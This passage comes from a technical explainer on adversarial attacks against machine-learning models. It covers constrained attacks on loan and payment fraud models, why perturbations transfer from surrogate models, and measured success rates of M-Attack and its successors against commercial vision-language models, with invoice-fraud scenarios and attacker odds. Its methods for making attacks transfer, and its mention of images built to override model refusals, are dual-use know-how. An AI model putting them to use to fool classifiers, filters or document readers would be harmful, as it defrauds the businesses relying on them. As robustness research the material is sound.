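Zeng and colleagues limited each change to 0.1 in rescaled units and ran several versions of the attack. The simplest ignored the rules and discarded invalid records at the end. Another repaired the record after every step, for example by recalculating the instalment, and another both repaired the record this way and locked fields the attacker couldn't edit. The table shows the number of valid records whose predicted category changed, averaged over three runs.

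| Data | Invalid records discarded at the end | Record repaired at each step | Repaired, with locked fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Online payments | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

For loans, discarding invalid records at the end hid nearly all of the successful attacks. The test set holds about 26,800 loans by the paper's split, so 2,832 is roughly 11% of them if the attack covered the whole set.

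Locking fields increased the number of valid successes from 2,071 to 2,832 because more of the altered records were valid. Based on the paper's success shares, the attack changed about 2,830 predictions without locked fields, but only 73% of those records were valid. With locked fields, it changed nearly the same number, and all the records were valid. The attack apparently didn't need to alter the locked fields, and doing so only made records invalid.

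For online payments, locking fields removed almost all of the successes, so that model must have relied heavily on fields the attacker couldn't edit. According to *CaFA*, earlier papers reported low success rates for attacks that followed the rules and concluded that the rules themselves make models more robust. *CaFA* reports that a better search achieves higher success with less effort by the attacker. The loan results support its explanation that the low rates were partly due to weak attacks, while the payment results show that restricting what an attacker can edit sometimes does protect a model.

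The loan figure may overstate the attack's use to fraudsters because Zeng and colleagues count any changed prediction, which could include good loans made to look risky. The loan model also performed poorly before the attack, and a better one might be harder to fool. Its PR-AUC, a measure of how well it ranks risky cases above safe ones, was 0.308, compared with about 0.20 for random ranking.

On the two payment datasets, the attack couldn't change a record's categorical values, such as card type, although a real fraudster can use a different type of card. With each change limited to 0.1, the column for the original category never falls below 0.9 and the others never rise above 0.1, so the repair step always restores the original category.

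Zeng and colleagues limited every numeric field to within three standard deviations of its average, but this didn't help the loan model because a change of 0.1 rarely takes a normal value outside that range. Adversarial training raised the model's PR-AUC from 0.105 to 0.316 under the attack with locked fields.

Many lenders and payment companies use decision trees rather than neural networks. Gradient attacks don't work on XGBoost, a method that combines many trees, because its score changes in jumps. Zeng and colleagues therefore used Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help. When the attack ignored the rules, XGBoost scored higher than the neural network on loans (0.179 against 0.121) but lower on online payments (0.037 against 0.109). Switching to trees isn't a reliable defence, because random ranking would also score about 0.037 on the payments data.

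Some attacks need only the model's final decision, not a score. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) adapted two of these, BoundaryAttack and HopSkipJump, to produce valid records, and found that keeping the records valid added little to the running time. HopSkipJump created about four times as many adversarial records as BoundaryAttack, but its records were typically further from the originals. Both methods work by testing many slightly different records on the model, which is easy on a researcher's own computer, but a borrower would have to submit a new loan application for each one.

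## Why a perturbation made on one model works on another

A borrower who would have to file a new loan application for every query can avoid the queries by using a surrogate, a model he chooses or trains himself. He computes the perturbation with the surrogate's gradients and submits the result once.

The procedure is usually traced to *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016), which presented the first attack of this kind on a remotely hosted neural network whose design and training data the attacker didn't know. That version does query the attacked model, though only to label training examples for the surrogate:

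1. Collect a small set of typical inputs, such as ten images of each handwritten digit.
2. Ask the attacked model to label them.
3. Train the surrogate on the images and labels.
4. Make a new image from each old one by shifting its pixels in the direction that changes the surrogate's score for its label, and add it to the set.
5. Return to step 2.

Each round doubles the surrogate's training set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. The new images come from regions where the surrogate's output is changing, which helps it copy the attacked model's boundaries. Querying the attacked model with random noise instead didn't work. The surrogate's exact design made relatively little difference.

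A supplier can't send thousands of trial invoices, but he may be able to develop the perturbation on a surrogate model instead. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), Demontis, Melis and colleagues trained surrogates on 5,900 handwritten digits that the attacked model had never seen, without querying that model. Simple surrogates trained on a fifth of those digits worked about as well. An attacker can also download a public document model instead of training one.

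### When 60% of the signs agree

Suppose both models are linear, with weights $w_i$ in the attacked model and $v_i$ in the surrogate. The best perturbation for the surrogate changes each pixel by *ε* in the direction of the sign of $v_i$. The attacked model's score then shifts by

$$\varepsilon \sum_i w_i \,\text{sign}(v_i)$$

Changing a pixel helps the attack if the pixel's weights in the two models have the same sign, and works against it otherwise. If all the $w_i$ are equal in size and 60% of the signs agree, the shift is 60% minus 40%, or 20%, of the white-box shift $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$.

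In the earlier example with 10,000 pixels, a white-box change of 2 levels per pixel shifted the score by 0.78. A transferred change of the same size shifts it by 0.16, which is still about 20 times the typical effect of random noise. Reversing a score gap of 1.0 takes 13 levels per pixel with the transferred change, compared with 3 for the white-box change.

More generally, if a share *s* of the signs agree, the attacker keeps $2s - 1$ of the white-box shift. For a page of 1,024 by 768 pixels and a budget of 8 levels, that shift was 27.8, so agreement on 52% of the signs would reverse a gap of 1.0. Real models aren't linear, so this estimate is optimistic, but it suggests that two models may need very little in common for a perturbation to transfer between them.

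### Sensitivity, alignment and variability

Demontis and colleagues derived a similar result for any pair of models with gradients. For a small perturbation with an L2 limit, the attacked model's loss rises by about

$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon \,\|\nabla_x L\|_2 \,\cos\theta$$

Here $\|\nabla_x L\|_2$ is the size of the attacked model's gradient, or its sensitivity. It limits the damage whichever surrogate the attacker uses. The angle between the two models' gradients is $\theta$, so $\cos\theta$ measures their alignment. If all the weights are equal in size and 60% of them have the same sign in both models, the alignment is 0.2.

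Researchers have also measured how much a surrogate's loss at the perturbed input varies when the attacker trains the surrogate on different samples of data. Suppose three versions of a surrogate, each trained on a different sample, give losses of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. The perturbation probably exploits something that all three samples have in common. If the losses are 0.2, 1.8 and 4.0, the average is the same, but the perturbation depends heavily on one sample and is less likely to work on someone else's model.

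In tests on handwritten digits and Android malware, perturbations made on a surrogate did more of the damage of a white-box attack on the target when the two models' gradients were better aligned. Simpler versions of a model, whose loss training had kept smoother, were generally better surrogates. Complex versions gave smaller perturbations because their irregular loss has peaks close to the original input, but other models often don't have the same peaks.

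Attackers can also use surrogates against models that have no gradients, such as decision trees. Demontis and colleagues found a tree that distinguished an 8 from a 9 partly by checking whether one pixel was above 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation computed on another model raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, about 7 brightness levels, and changed the tree's classification. Forests of such trees were much more robust in the malware test, where the attacker could change only a few features.

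These models were small and chose between only two answers, and the largest network for the digits had two hidden layers of 50 units. An attacker also can't calculate the alignment without the attacked model's gradient. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why a perturbation transferred than for predicting whether one will.

### Boundaries that lie close together

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured how far images of digits were from the decision boundaries of different models. In the direction of an attack, the surrogate's boundary was an average L2 distance of 1.64 away, and the gap between it and a second network's boundary was only 0.32. A perturbation that goes slightly further than necessary on the surrogate will therefore often cross both boundaries. Adversarial training, in the form then in use, increased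 the gap to 0.63, which is still far too small to stop perturbations of size 5 from crossing both.

Many different directions of perturbation can also change a model's answer. If a fraction *α* of the best direction's effect is enough to change a linear model's answer, up to $1/\alpha^2$ mutually perpendicular directions can change it. If a fifth of the effect is enough, there are up to 25 such directions. Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled one network, of which an average of 25 also fooled another. For a pair of convolutional networks, the averages were only 15 and 2.

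Evidence from larger models is more mixed. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared five models that classify photographs into 1,000 categories. The gradients of different models were almost at right angles, which seems to contradict the idea that transfer comes from similar gradients. But when they plotted the models' predictions on a plane through one photograph, the boundaries around the correct category aligned well.

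One explanation is that a gradient describes the slope only at the original image, while the position of a decision boundary depends on how the model behaves further from that image. The two models' gradients may also be aligned slightly, but enough to help a perturbation transfer. If 52% of their signs agree, the cosine between the sign vectors is only 0.04, which would look like a right angle in most tables.

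The distance a perturbation moves an image affected transfer in Liu and colleagues' results. Perturbations averaging less than 2 levels per pixel fooled the surrogate but transferred poorly, so they used about 23 levels for most of their tests on single surrogates. The map also showed a small hole in one model's region of correct answers, and a perturbation that ends in such a hole fools only that model.

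### Patterns that both models learn

Different models' decision boundaries probably lie close together because models trained for the same task learn many of the same patterns. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' account, in which models learn faint but predictive features. It also fits Nakkiran's result that perturbations that avoided shared patterns rarely transferred.

The model with 10,000 faint features shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a company and an attacker each estimate the weights from their own labelled examples, with none in common. The attacker then computes a perturbation on his model and uses it on the company's:

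| Labelled examples per model | Weights with the same sign | Share of the white-box shift that transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 72% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 99.7% | 99.7% |

With more examples, both models get closer to the true weights and therefore to each other. The attacker needs enough data of the same kind as the company's, but not the company's data itself. At 1,000 examples, the transferred shift is larger than the 43% it would be if the weights were all the same size, because the company's weights with the wrong sign tend to be small.

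Tramèr and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the data, moving an input along the difference between the averages of two categories fools linear classifiers and some more complex ones. Computing this perturbation requires no surrogate. But they also built a version of MNIST on which a linear model and a quadratic one were both accurate and both vulnerable, yet perturbations didn't transfer between them.

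### A common starting point

Many developers adapt a public model instead of training one from scratch, so an attacker may have a model closely related to the one they are attacking. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, tested whether attacks transfer between 13 versions of a Llama 3 language model. Most of the versions had been further trained on one of three datasets. The attacks added optimised vectors to one version's internal representation of the text. They often worked just as well on the other versions, but almost never transferred between independently developed models.

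The internal representations of the related versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models. Gupta and colleagues illustrate why this matters with two networks that compute exactly the same function but store their features in differently rotated directions. Any change to the input has the same effect on both networks' outputs, but a change to one network's internal representation generally doesn't have the same effect when applied to the other, because the same vector represents different features there.

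For a random rotation in *H* dimensions, the typical size of the transferred effect, as a share of the original, is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With 768 dimensions this is 3%, and the effect has the wrong sign half the time. Results from ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights mostly fit this prediction. Pixel perturbations transferred between them, but perturbations of internal layers mostly did not, apart from some in the first layer.

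An outside supplier can change only the page, so he can't run the kind of attack that failed here. But if the company's model uses the same image encoder as his surrogate and the company prepares the image in the same way, his page will produce the same internal representation in both. LLaVA, for example, uses a ready-made version of CLIP, a public model trained to match images with captions. Companies rarely disclose such details about commercial models.

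### Why a chosen wrong answer rarely carries over

An untargeted perturbation only has to push the input out of the region where the attacked model answers correctly. A targeted one also has to push it into the region for the chosen answer, and what lies beyond the first boundary varies much more between models. In the plane that Liu and colleagues mapped, no model gave more than 21 of its 1,000 possible answers, so most targets did not appear there, and the regions further out differed from model to model.

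Different models sometimes make the same mistake. Three related networks all classified the clownfish in that photograph as an "orange" at the first decision boundary, but the attacker doesn't choose that label. When the attacker chose a target label and used a single surrogate, the other models returned that label for at most 4% of the images. Chen and Xu's watermarks had a similar problem with Tesseract.

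Making the attacked model return a specific wrong number is harder still. Suppose a transferred perturbation makes the model misread each digit of 1,250 half the time, with all nine wrong digits equally likely. The model will get at least one digit wrong 94% of the time, but it will return 7,250 only 0.7% of the time. A targeted perturbation should do better, since it is optimised to change the 1 to a 7 and leave the other digits alone, but both effects have to transfer. The two models may also split the amount into different tokens, in which case the attacker has optimised for a sequence that the attacked model never produces.

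### Momentum and random crops

The simplest way to improve transfer is to keep optimizing the perturbation after the surrogate gives the wrong answer, so that it also crosses other models' decision boundaries that are slightly further away. Most other methods are designed to keep the perturbation from depending on quirks of the surrogate.

Momentum does this by averaging gradients over successive steps. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, trace its use in attacks to a 2018 method called MI-FGSM. If $g_t$ is the gradient at step *t*, the attacker follows

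$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1 - \beta)\, g_t$$

Suppose the slope for one pixel alternates between 1.2 and −0.8. An attack that follows only the sign brightens the pixel and then darkens it by the same amount, so it makes no progress even though the average slope is 0.2. With momentum at *β* = 0.9, the first four values of *m* are 0.12, 0.03, 0.15 and 0.05. All are positive, so the attack brightens the pixel at every step. The fluctuations are more likely than the average to be specific to the surrogate, so momentum mainly addresses the variability that Demontis and colleagues measured.

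Random resizing and cropping address a different problem, which is that a perturbation computed from one crop may depend largely on where the model's patch boundaries fall. Many image encoders are vision transformers, which cut the image into a fixed grid of patches. Shifting the image even slightly changes the contents of every patch, and another model may use a different grid. Zhao and colleagues found that the gradients from two crops of the same image had a similarity below 0.1 when the crops overlapped by less than 80%.

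They average the gradients from several crops at each step. If a single crop's gradient has variance $\sigma^2$ and the crops' individual errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the variance for *K* crops is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2$$

If the gradients from ten crops had a pairwise correlation of 0.05, averaging them would reduce the variance to 14.5% of that of a single crop's gradient. The averaged gradient is more likely to reflect the content of the image, which other models also respond to. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, averaging and their other changes raised the similarity of successive gradients from almost zero to about 0.2.

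### Several surrogates at once

An attacker can also look for one perturbation that fools several surrogates. Such a perturbation is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one model, so it is more likely to work on another. In the linear example, suppose each surrogate matches the attacked model on 60% of the signs, and the mismatches are independent across surrogates. If the attacker sets each pixel's sign by majority vote, the transferred shift rises from 20% of the white-box shift with one surrogate to 30% with three, 37% with five, and 47% with nine.

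Real surrogates often have the same quirks, so the gain from combining them may be smaller. Gupta and colleagues saw no clear benefit from using up to seven surrogates, but their surrogates all had the same design and training data. Liu and colleagues combined four different networks by averaging their output probabilities, and for the first time they saw many perturbations produce the attacker's chosen label on another model. This worked only with repeated steps; a single large step did no better than it had with one surrogate, perhaps because the combined gradient is almost at right angles to each model's own gradient.

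### Matching what an image encoder produces

For large vision-language models, recent attacks often ignore the final answer and work on the image encoder. M-Attack, the method in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), starts with an ordinary picture and a target picture of something else. At each step it crops and resizes the pictures at random, then changes the first so that three CLIP encoders give it a representation more like the target's:

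$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \text{average over encoders } f \text{ of } \cos\big(f(\text{crop}(x + \delta)),\, f(\text{crop}(x_{\text{target}}))\big)$$

The method relies on encoders having learned similar features from similar collections of images. When Li and colleagues compared whole images instead of crops, they got the closest match on the surrogates but the worst transfer, which suggests that the perturbation had overfitted to the surrogates. Failed attacks by earlier methods sometimes led commercial models to call the picture "blurry" or "abstract", so a targeted attack can miss its goal and still damage the answer.

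Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SGHA-Attack*, attribute such overfitting to using a single target picture and only the encoder's last layer. They generate many pictures of the target, keep those that best match its description, and give the closest ones more weight. They also match the representations in several intermediate layers. This should help the perturbation transfer to a model that shares the general idea of the target but not the surrogate's exact final representation. Zhao and colleagues likewise added related target pictures to M-Attack, along with momentum, averaged crops and a more varied set of encoders. Together these changes raised M-Attack's success rate against GPT-6 Astra from 40% to 60%.

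These results limit a conclusion of Gupta and colleagues, who argue that images behave like changes to a model's internals because each vision-language model has its own adapter between the image encoder and the language model. They use this to explain why two earlier studies couldn't transfer images designed to override a model's refusals. M-Attack's images do transfer, but they are designed to make the model identify a different object. Compared with overriding refusals, that probably depends more on what encoders have in common and less on any one adapter.

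Using an encoder trained on captions may not help much with invoices. Two pages that differ only in whether the total is 1,250.00 or 7,250.00 look almost identical overall, so the encoder may give them nearly the same representation. The attacker would then have little difference to target. Li and colleagues tested photographs, where the source and target show different things.

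## How often perturbations transfer: the measured rates

Published success rates for M-Attack on GPT-4o range from 5.6% to 95%, all with the same limit of 16 levels of change per pixel. Most of that gap comes from differences in what researchers counted as a success. A transfer rate therefore means little without the attacker's goal, the limit on pixel changes, the denominator, who or what judged success, and a comparison with random changes of the same size.

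### What a rate depends on

Perturbations transfer less often when the attacker wants a specific answer than when any wrong answer will do. Wang and colleagues tested M-Attack alongside their own SGHA-Attack. M-Attack made GPT-4o misdescribe 87% of 100 photographs, but GPT-4o described the attacker's chosen content in only 47%. On Claude 3.5, the figures were 52% and 7%.

Attacks succeed much more often with a larger budget. In the original tests by Li and colleagues, M-Attack succeeded on GPT-4o 26% of the time with changes of up to 4 levels, 82% with 8 and 95% with 16. Document studies have used budgets from about 5 levels to 51, so their rates aren't directly comparable with these or with each other.

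A transfer rate can be calculated over all perturbations or only over those that fooled the surrogate. The choice can matter a lot when the surrogate is hard to fool, as were the adversarially trained classifiers that Fronteau and colleagues used. One set of perturbations lowered the surrogate's accuracy by 2.9 percentage points but lowered an undefended model's accuracy by 6.9 points. Counting only the perturbations that fooled the surrogate would miss more than half of the undefended model's added errors.

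Because a description of a photograph isn't simply right or wrong, as a classifier's answer is, Li and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of two descriptions from 0 to 1 and counted any score above 0.3 as a success. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) requires a score above 0.5. It introduces PRAF-Attack, a successor to M-Attack, and shares its lead author with the SGHA-Attack paper.

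Random changes, which an attacker can make without a surrogate, also cause errors. Only errors beyond those caused by random changes of the same size are evidence of transfer.

| Study and attacked model | Goal | Budget | Measure | Transferred changes | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fronteau and colleagues, EfficientNet | Any wrong category | 5 levels | Accuracy on 1,000 pages | 90.8% to 83.9% | Not tested |
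| Fronteau and colleagues, ResNet | Any wrong category | 5 levels | Accuracy on 1,000 pages | 89.0% to 81.7% | Not tested |
| Nguyen Tien and Le, LayoutLMv2 | Any error | 60% box overlap, 10% of characters | F1 points lost on FUNSD | 55.5 | 40.8 |
| Nguyen Tien and Le, ERNIE-Layout | Any error | Same | F1 points lost on FUNSD | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| Nguyen Tien and Le, GPT-4.1 mini | Any error | Same | F1 points lost on FUNSD | 3.4 | 1.9 |
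| Chen and Xu, Tesseract | One chosen character | 51 levels in a watermark | Chosen reading of 158 sentences | 19.0% | Not tested |
| Li and colleagues, M-Attack on GPT-4o | Chosen picture | 16 levels | Similarity above 0.3, 100 photographs | 95% | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues, M-Attack on GPT-4o | Chosen description | 16 levels | GPT-4 as judge, 100 photographs | 47% | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues, PRAF-Attack on GPT-5.4 | Chosen picture | 16 levels | Similarity above 0.5, 1,000 photographs | 60.8% | Not tested |

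The lack of a comparison with random noise matters a lot for untargeted attacks but little for the targeted attacks on photographs, because noise is very unlikely to make a model describe one particular other picture. In the PRAF-Attack tests, an older attack called COA failed on all 1,000 photographs for each of six commercial models, so accidental matches must be rare.

### Document classifiers

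In Fronteau and colleagues' tests, transferred perturbations reduced accuracy by about a twelfth as much as white-box ones. With the same budget and number of steps, white-box attacks reduced the accuracy of both undefended classifiers to below 1%, while transferred attacks left it above 80%. A single large step left EfficientNet at 83.6% and ResNet at 80.8%, so it transferred about as well as 20 steps with momentum, although momentum is supposed to help transfer.

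The surrogates learned from the same 360,000 pages as the attacked models, which gave the attacker a big advantage. A supplier could download RVL-CDIP, but not a company's own archive of labelled invoices. The researchers also made perturbations only on adversarially trained surrogates, so the paper doesn't show whether perturbations made on ordinary ones would transfer better or worse.

Fronteau and colleagues report that perturbations with a budget of 0.10, or about 26 pixel levels, caused losses of up to 36 points in models without adversarial training and less than 4 points in adversarially trained models. The 36 points are an upper limit on the effect of transfer, because random noise of the same size might cause some of the same errors on a page only 240 pixels wide.

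JPEG compression made the models more vulnerable to transferred perturbations. At the smaller budget, EfficientNet lost about 7 points without compression and 14 to 15 with it. ResNet lost 7 to 8 without it and 8 to 12 with it. Both models had already lost 3 to 4 points to compression on clean pages, which suggests that compression removed detail they relied on and left more pages close to a decision boundary.

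This is almost the reverse of EfficientNet's white-box results, where JPEG compression seemed to protect the model against one of the iterated attacks. A company that tested compression only against that attack could conclude that it helps and end up more vulnerable to attackers who have no access to its model.

A transfer counts as successful here if the model puts the page in any wrong category, so a supplier who wants his invoice in a particular queue would succeed less often than these rates.

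### Form extraction

The loss in form reading is much larger, but most of it doesn't come from transfer. Nguyen Tien and Le optimised changes on LayoutLMv3 and applied them to LayoutLMv2, which lost 55.5 F1 points on scanned forms. Random changes to the boxes, pixels and text lowered its score by 40.8 points, and an attacker could make those without having LayoutLMv3 or computing gradients. Transfer can therefore account for at most the remaining 14.7 points.

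The same subtraction leaves much less for the other models:

| Attacked model | Documents | Optimised changes | Random changes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv2 | Receipts (CORD) | 40.3 | 34.6 | 5.7 |
| GeoLayoutLM | Forms (FUNSD) | 53.6 | 49.1 | 4.5 |
| ERNIE-Layout | Forms (FUNSD) | 6.7 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| ERNIE-Layout | Receipts (CORD) | 3.3 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Forms (FUNSD) | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
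| GPT-4.1 mini | Receipts (SROIE) | 6.8 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3 (1 billion parameters) | Receipts (SROIE) | 7.9 | 2.4 | 5.5 |

Differences of a point or two may be chance. Random changes *improved* the score of a slightly larger Llama model on the forms by 1.1 points, which is hard to explain except as measurement noise. But the optimised changes did more damage than the random ones in nearly every comparison, so some transfer is likely, though its size is uncertain.

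When only the boxes moved, optimisation added 5.4 points of damage on the surrogate, LayoutLMv3, and 1.5 on LayoutLMv2, as expected if part of the effect carried over. When pixels and text changed too, it added only 0.3 points on LayoutLMv3 but 14.7 on LayoutLMv2. That 14.7-point difference is the largest, but the attack can't easily have learned it from the surrogate, where optimisation made almost no difference.

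The optimised changes may have been larger. Both kinds of change had to keep the same minimum overlap, but an optimised box might end up closer to that limit than a random one. The paper doesn't report how far the boxes moved on average, so the 14.7 points can't be attributed to transfer alone.

GPT-4.1 mini is the only commercial model in this group of results. It received recognised text and box positions rather than the page image, so its score measures the effect of tampering with the OCR output, which a supplier normally can't do. The score doesn't show whether altered pixels would fool the model.

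### How M-Attack's 90% came about

Li and colleagues claim success rates of 95% on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and 94% on its o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The rates were lower on other companies' models, at 78% on Gemini 2.0 and 37% on Claude 3.7. Extended reasoning made little difference, with a rate of 35% on the reasoning version of Claude 3.7. The researchers suggest that this is because the reasoning happens in text, after the same image-processing components have misread the picture.

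To evaluate each attack, the commercial model described both the attacked photograph and the target picture, and a language model then rated how similar the two descriptions were. Under the rating instructions, a score between 0.3 and 0.5 means the descriptions share a general theme but otherwise differ, so an attack could succeed without the commercial model naming the right object.

They repeated the test on 1,000 photographs and published the results for several thresholds:

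| Score must exceed | Rough meaning of that score | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Same general theme | 86.8% | 76.3% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | Same subject, but details missing | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | Same subject and core meaning | 39.9% | 28.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.8 | Same subject, closely related descriptions | 23.4% | 15.0% | 1.7% |
| 0.9 | Close to identical in meaning | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

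The appropriate row depends on the harm. An attack that makes a weapons filter classify pictures of weapons as kitchen utensils only needs to get the general theme across. If the attacker needs the model to output a particular fact, even the last row may overstate how often the attack succeeds.

A second measure gave similar results. The researchers labelled the target pictures with keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and checked how many appeared in the model's description. GPT-4o's descriptions matched at least one keyword in 82% of cases, more than half the keywords in 54% and all of them in 13%.

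The 47% that Wang and colleagues measured for the same attack falls between the rates for thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7. Besides using a different judge, they used different photographs and had an image generator make the target pictures from captions. At a budget of 8 levels, they measured 4%, compared with Li and colleagues' 82%, but they ran the attack for 100 steps instead of 300. Wang and colleagues' own SGHA-Attack reached 79% on GPT-4o at 16 levels and 20% at 8.

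### Newer commercial models

Commercial models change every few months, so a rate measured on GPT-4o may not apply to later models. Wang and colleagues tested M-Attack and several of its successors on newer models, using a budget of 16 levels, 1,000 image pairs and a similarity threshold of 0.5. M-Attack-v2 is Zhao and colleagues' improved version of M-Attack.

| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 3.1 | Claude 4.6 | Claude 4.7 |
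|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 68.1% | 23.0% | 44.2% | 27.9% | 44.2% | 52.7% |
| M-Attack-v2 | 83.9% | 36.9% | 63.0% | 43.8% | 64.5% | 70.2% |
| MPCAttack | 87.9% | 38.3% | 72.9% | 62.5% | 67.1% | 72.4% |
| PRAF-Attack | 92.5% | 60.8% | 81.3% | 70.2% | 69.2% | 76.5% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 resisted every attack in the table better than older models from the same companies, but Claude became more vulnerable. At the same threshold and budget, M-Attack succeeded on 5.5% of photographs for Claude 3.5 in Li and colleagues' test and on 52.7% for Claude 4.7 here. The two tests used different target pictures, but their results for GPT-4o were fairly similar (61.4% and 68.1%), so the test set probably doesn't explain the tenfold increase. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what changed, and the paper says only that several factors may be involved.

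Better attacks reversed much of the drop in success rates. M-Attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 less than a quarter of the time, while PRAF-Attack, published about 14 months later, succeeded three-fifths of the time. A low transfer rate may therefore mean only that nobody has yet found a good attack for that model.

Success rates from small tests can be off by several points. In a separate experiment on 100 randomly chosen pairs, PRAF-Attack succeeded on GPT-5.4 69% of the time, 8 points more than on the full set of 1,000. Li and colleagues' main figures come from 100 photographs, so a gap of a few points between two models in their tests means very little.

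Two other papers from 2026 also describe at least some commercial models as harder targets. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that simple transfer works less well on commercial models than on open ones, and attributes this to larger differences from the surrogate. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) says existing targeted attacks have limited effectiveness against advanced commercial models. Researchers who propose a new attack have a reason to call the old ones weak, but the description is fair at a strict threshold.

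*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) used an easier goal. The attack altered both a picture and its caption, and the model had to say whether the two matched. The small GPT-5 models tested were more robust than the small GPT-4.1 models. Among open models, an older attack called SGA succeeded 65% and 67% of the time on two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, but 91% on a version of LLaVA. All the perturbations came from one surrogate, so even for a fixed attack, the success rate depends heavily on the target model.

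### Earlier cloud services and failed transfers

In 2022, before general-purpose vision-language models became common, Mao and colleagues published *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, a large study of transfer attacks on commercial cloud image classifiers. It found that several rules from laboratory models didn't hold. Demontis and colleagues had generally found simple surrogates to be better, but against these services they weren't reliably better, and no surrogate design was best throughout. The services have since changed too much for the study's success rates to be a good guide to current products, but its findings are still a good reason not to estimate a commercial service's transfer rate from tests between two laboratory models.

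Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that images optimised to override one vision-language model's refusals generally did not work on other models. M-Attack's high transfer rates for changing what a model recognises in a photograph therefore do not extend to every kind of control over its output.

### Changed amounts on document services

No published study appears to measure how often a transferred perturbation makes a current commercial document service return a false amount chosen by the attacker. Pintore and colleagues come closest to this kind of fraud with a white-box attack on question answering about invoices, but they leave transfer to future work.

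The nearest figure is Chen and Xu's 19% for Tesseract, but that test is from 2020, and the attacker only had to change one Chinese character to a similar-looking one.

The photograph studies can't fill the gap. Li and colleagues shrank their pictures to 224 by 224 pixels, too small for an invoice's text to be legible. Their judge was also instructed to ignore fine details. Two invoices that differ only in the total would get nearly identical one-sentence descriptions, so the judge would probably count the attack as a success even if the attacker had changed nothing.

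Attacks meant to make a model read a specific false amount probably transfer far less often than attacks on photographs, because the attacker needs several exact digits rather than a general theme. This is an inference from how the attacks work, but a vendor could test it by counting how often its model reads the exact false amount and comparing that with the misreadings caused by random noise of the same size.

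### The attacker's arithmetic

A low transfer rate doesn't make an attack harmless, because the attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Nobody has measured how often perturbed invoices produce the false amount, and an attacker's chance of success over repeated attempts depends heavily on that rate. If it is 5%, the probability that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. If it is 1%, the probability is 18%, and if it is 0.1%, the probability is 2%.

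Computing the perturbations would take very little time, and submitting 20 invoices without arousing suspicion is harder. Wang and colleagues needed an average of 109 seconds per picture, so 20 pictures would take about 36 minutes. Invoices would take longer because they are larger than those pictures.

The attempts are also probably not independent. If the attacker uses the same surrogate each time and the targeted company always uses the same software, the perturbations may all work or all fail for the same reason. Suppose one company in ten uses software that the perturbations fool half the time, and the other nine use software that they never fool. The average success rate is still 5%, but if the attacker sends 20 invoices to one randomly chosen company, the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 10%. After a few failures, the attacker would do better to choose another company.

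Spreading the invoices over 20 companies brings the chance back to 64% if each company's software is an independent draw. But many companies buy the same few products. If all 20 used the same reader and processed images in the same way, sending them the same perturbed page would amount to a single attempt, although all 20 could pay if it worked.

Failed attempts can also expose the attacker. Suppose each invoice has a 5% chance of producing the false amount and a 10% chance of producing an error odd enough that a clerk investigates the supplier, which ends the fraud. The chance of success within 20 attempts is then 32%, compared with 64% if there were no risk of investigation.

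## What detectors can and cannot catch

A detector tries to recognise the perturbation itself and set the page aside for review, so that the company doesn't have to rely on a clerk noticing an odd total. Reliable detection would make repeated attempts much riskier for an attacker. But most detectors that researchers have examined closely failed once the attacker designed perturbations to evade them, even though detection looks easier than the document model's task because it doesn't require working out what the page really says.

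### How the main kinds of detector work

A statistical detector calculates a number from the image, or from the model's internal activity, and flags pages for which the number is unusual. Kernel density estimation, for example, compares the activity *h* in a network's last hidden layer with the activity for the training examples $X_t$ that have the predicted label *t*:

$$K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|} \sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|h(x) - h(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

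Here *σ* sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. If the software files a page under "travel" but *K* is low, the page doesn't resemble the travel invoices in the training data. The method assumes that a perturbation moves a page away from the region where real pages lie.

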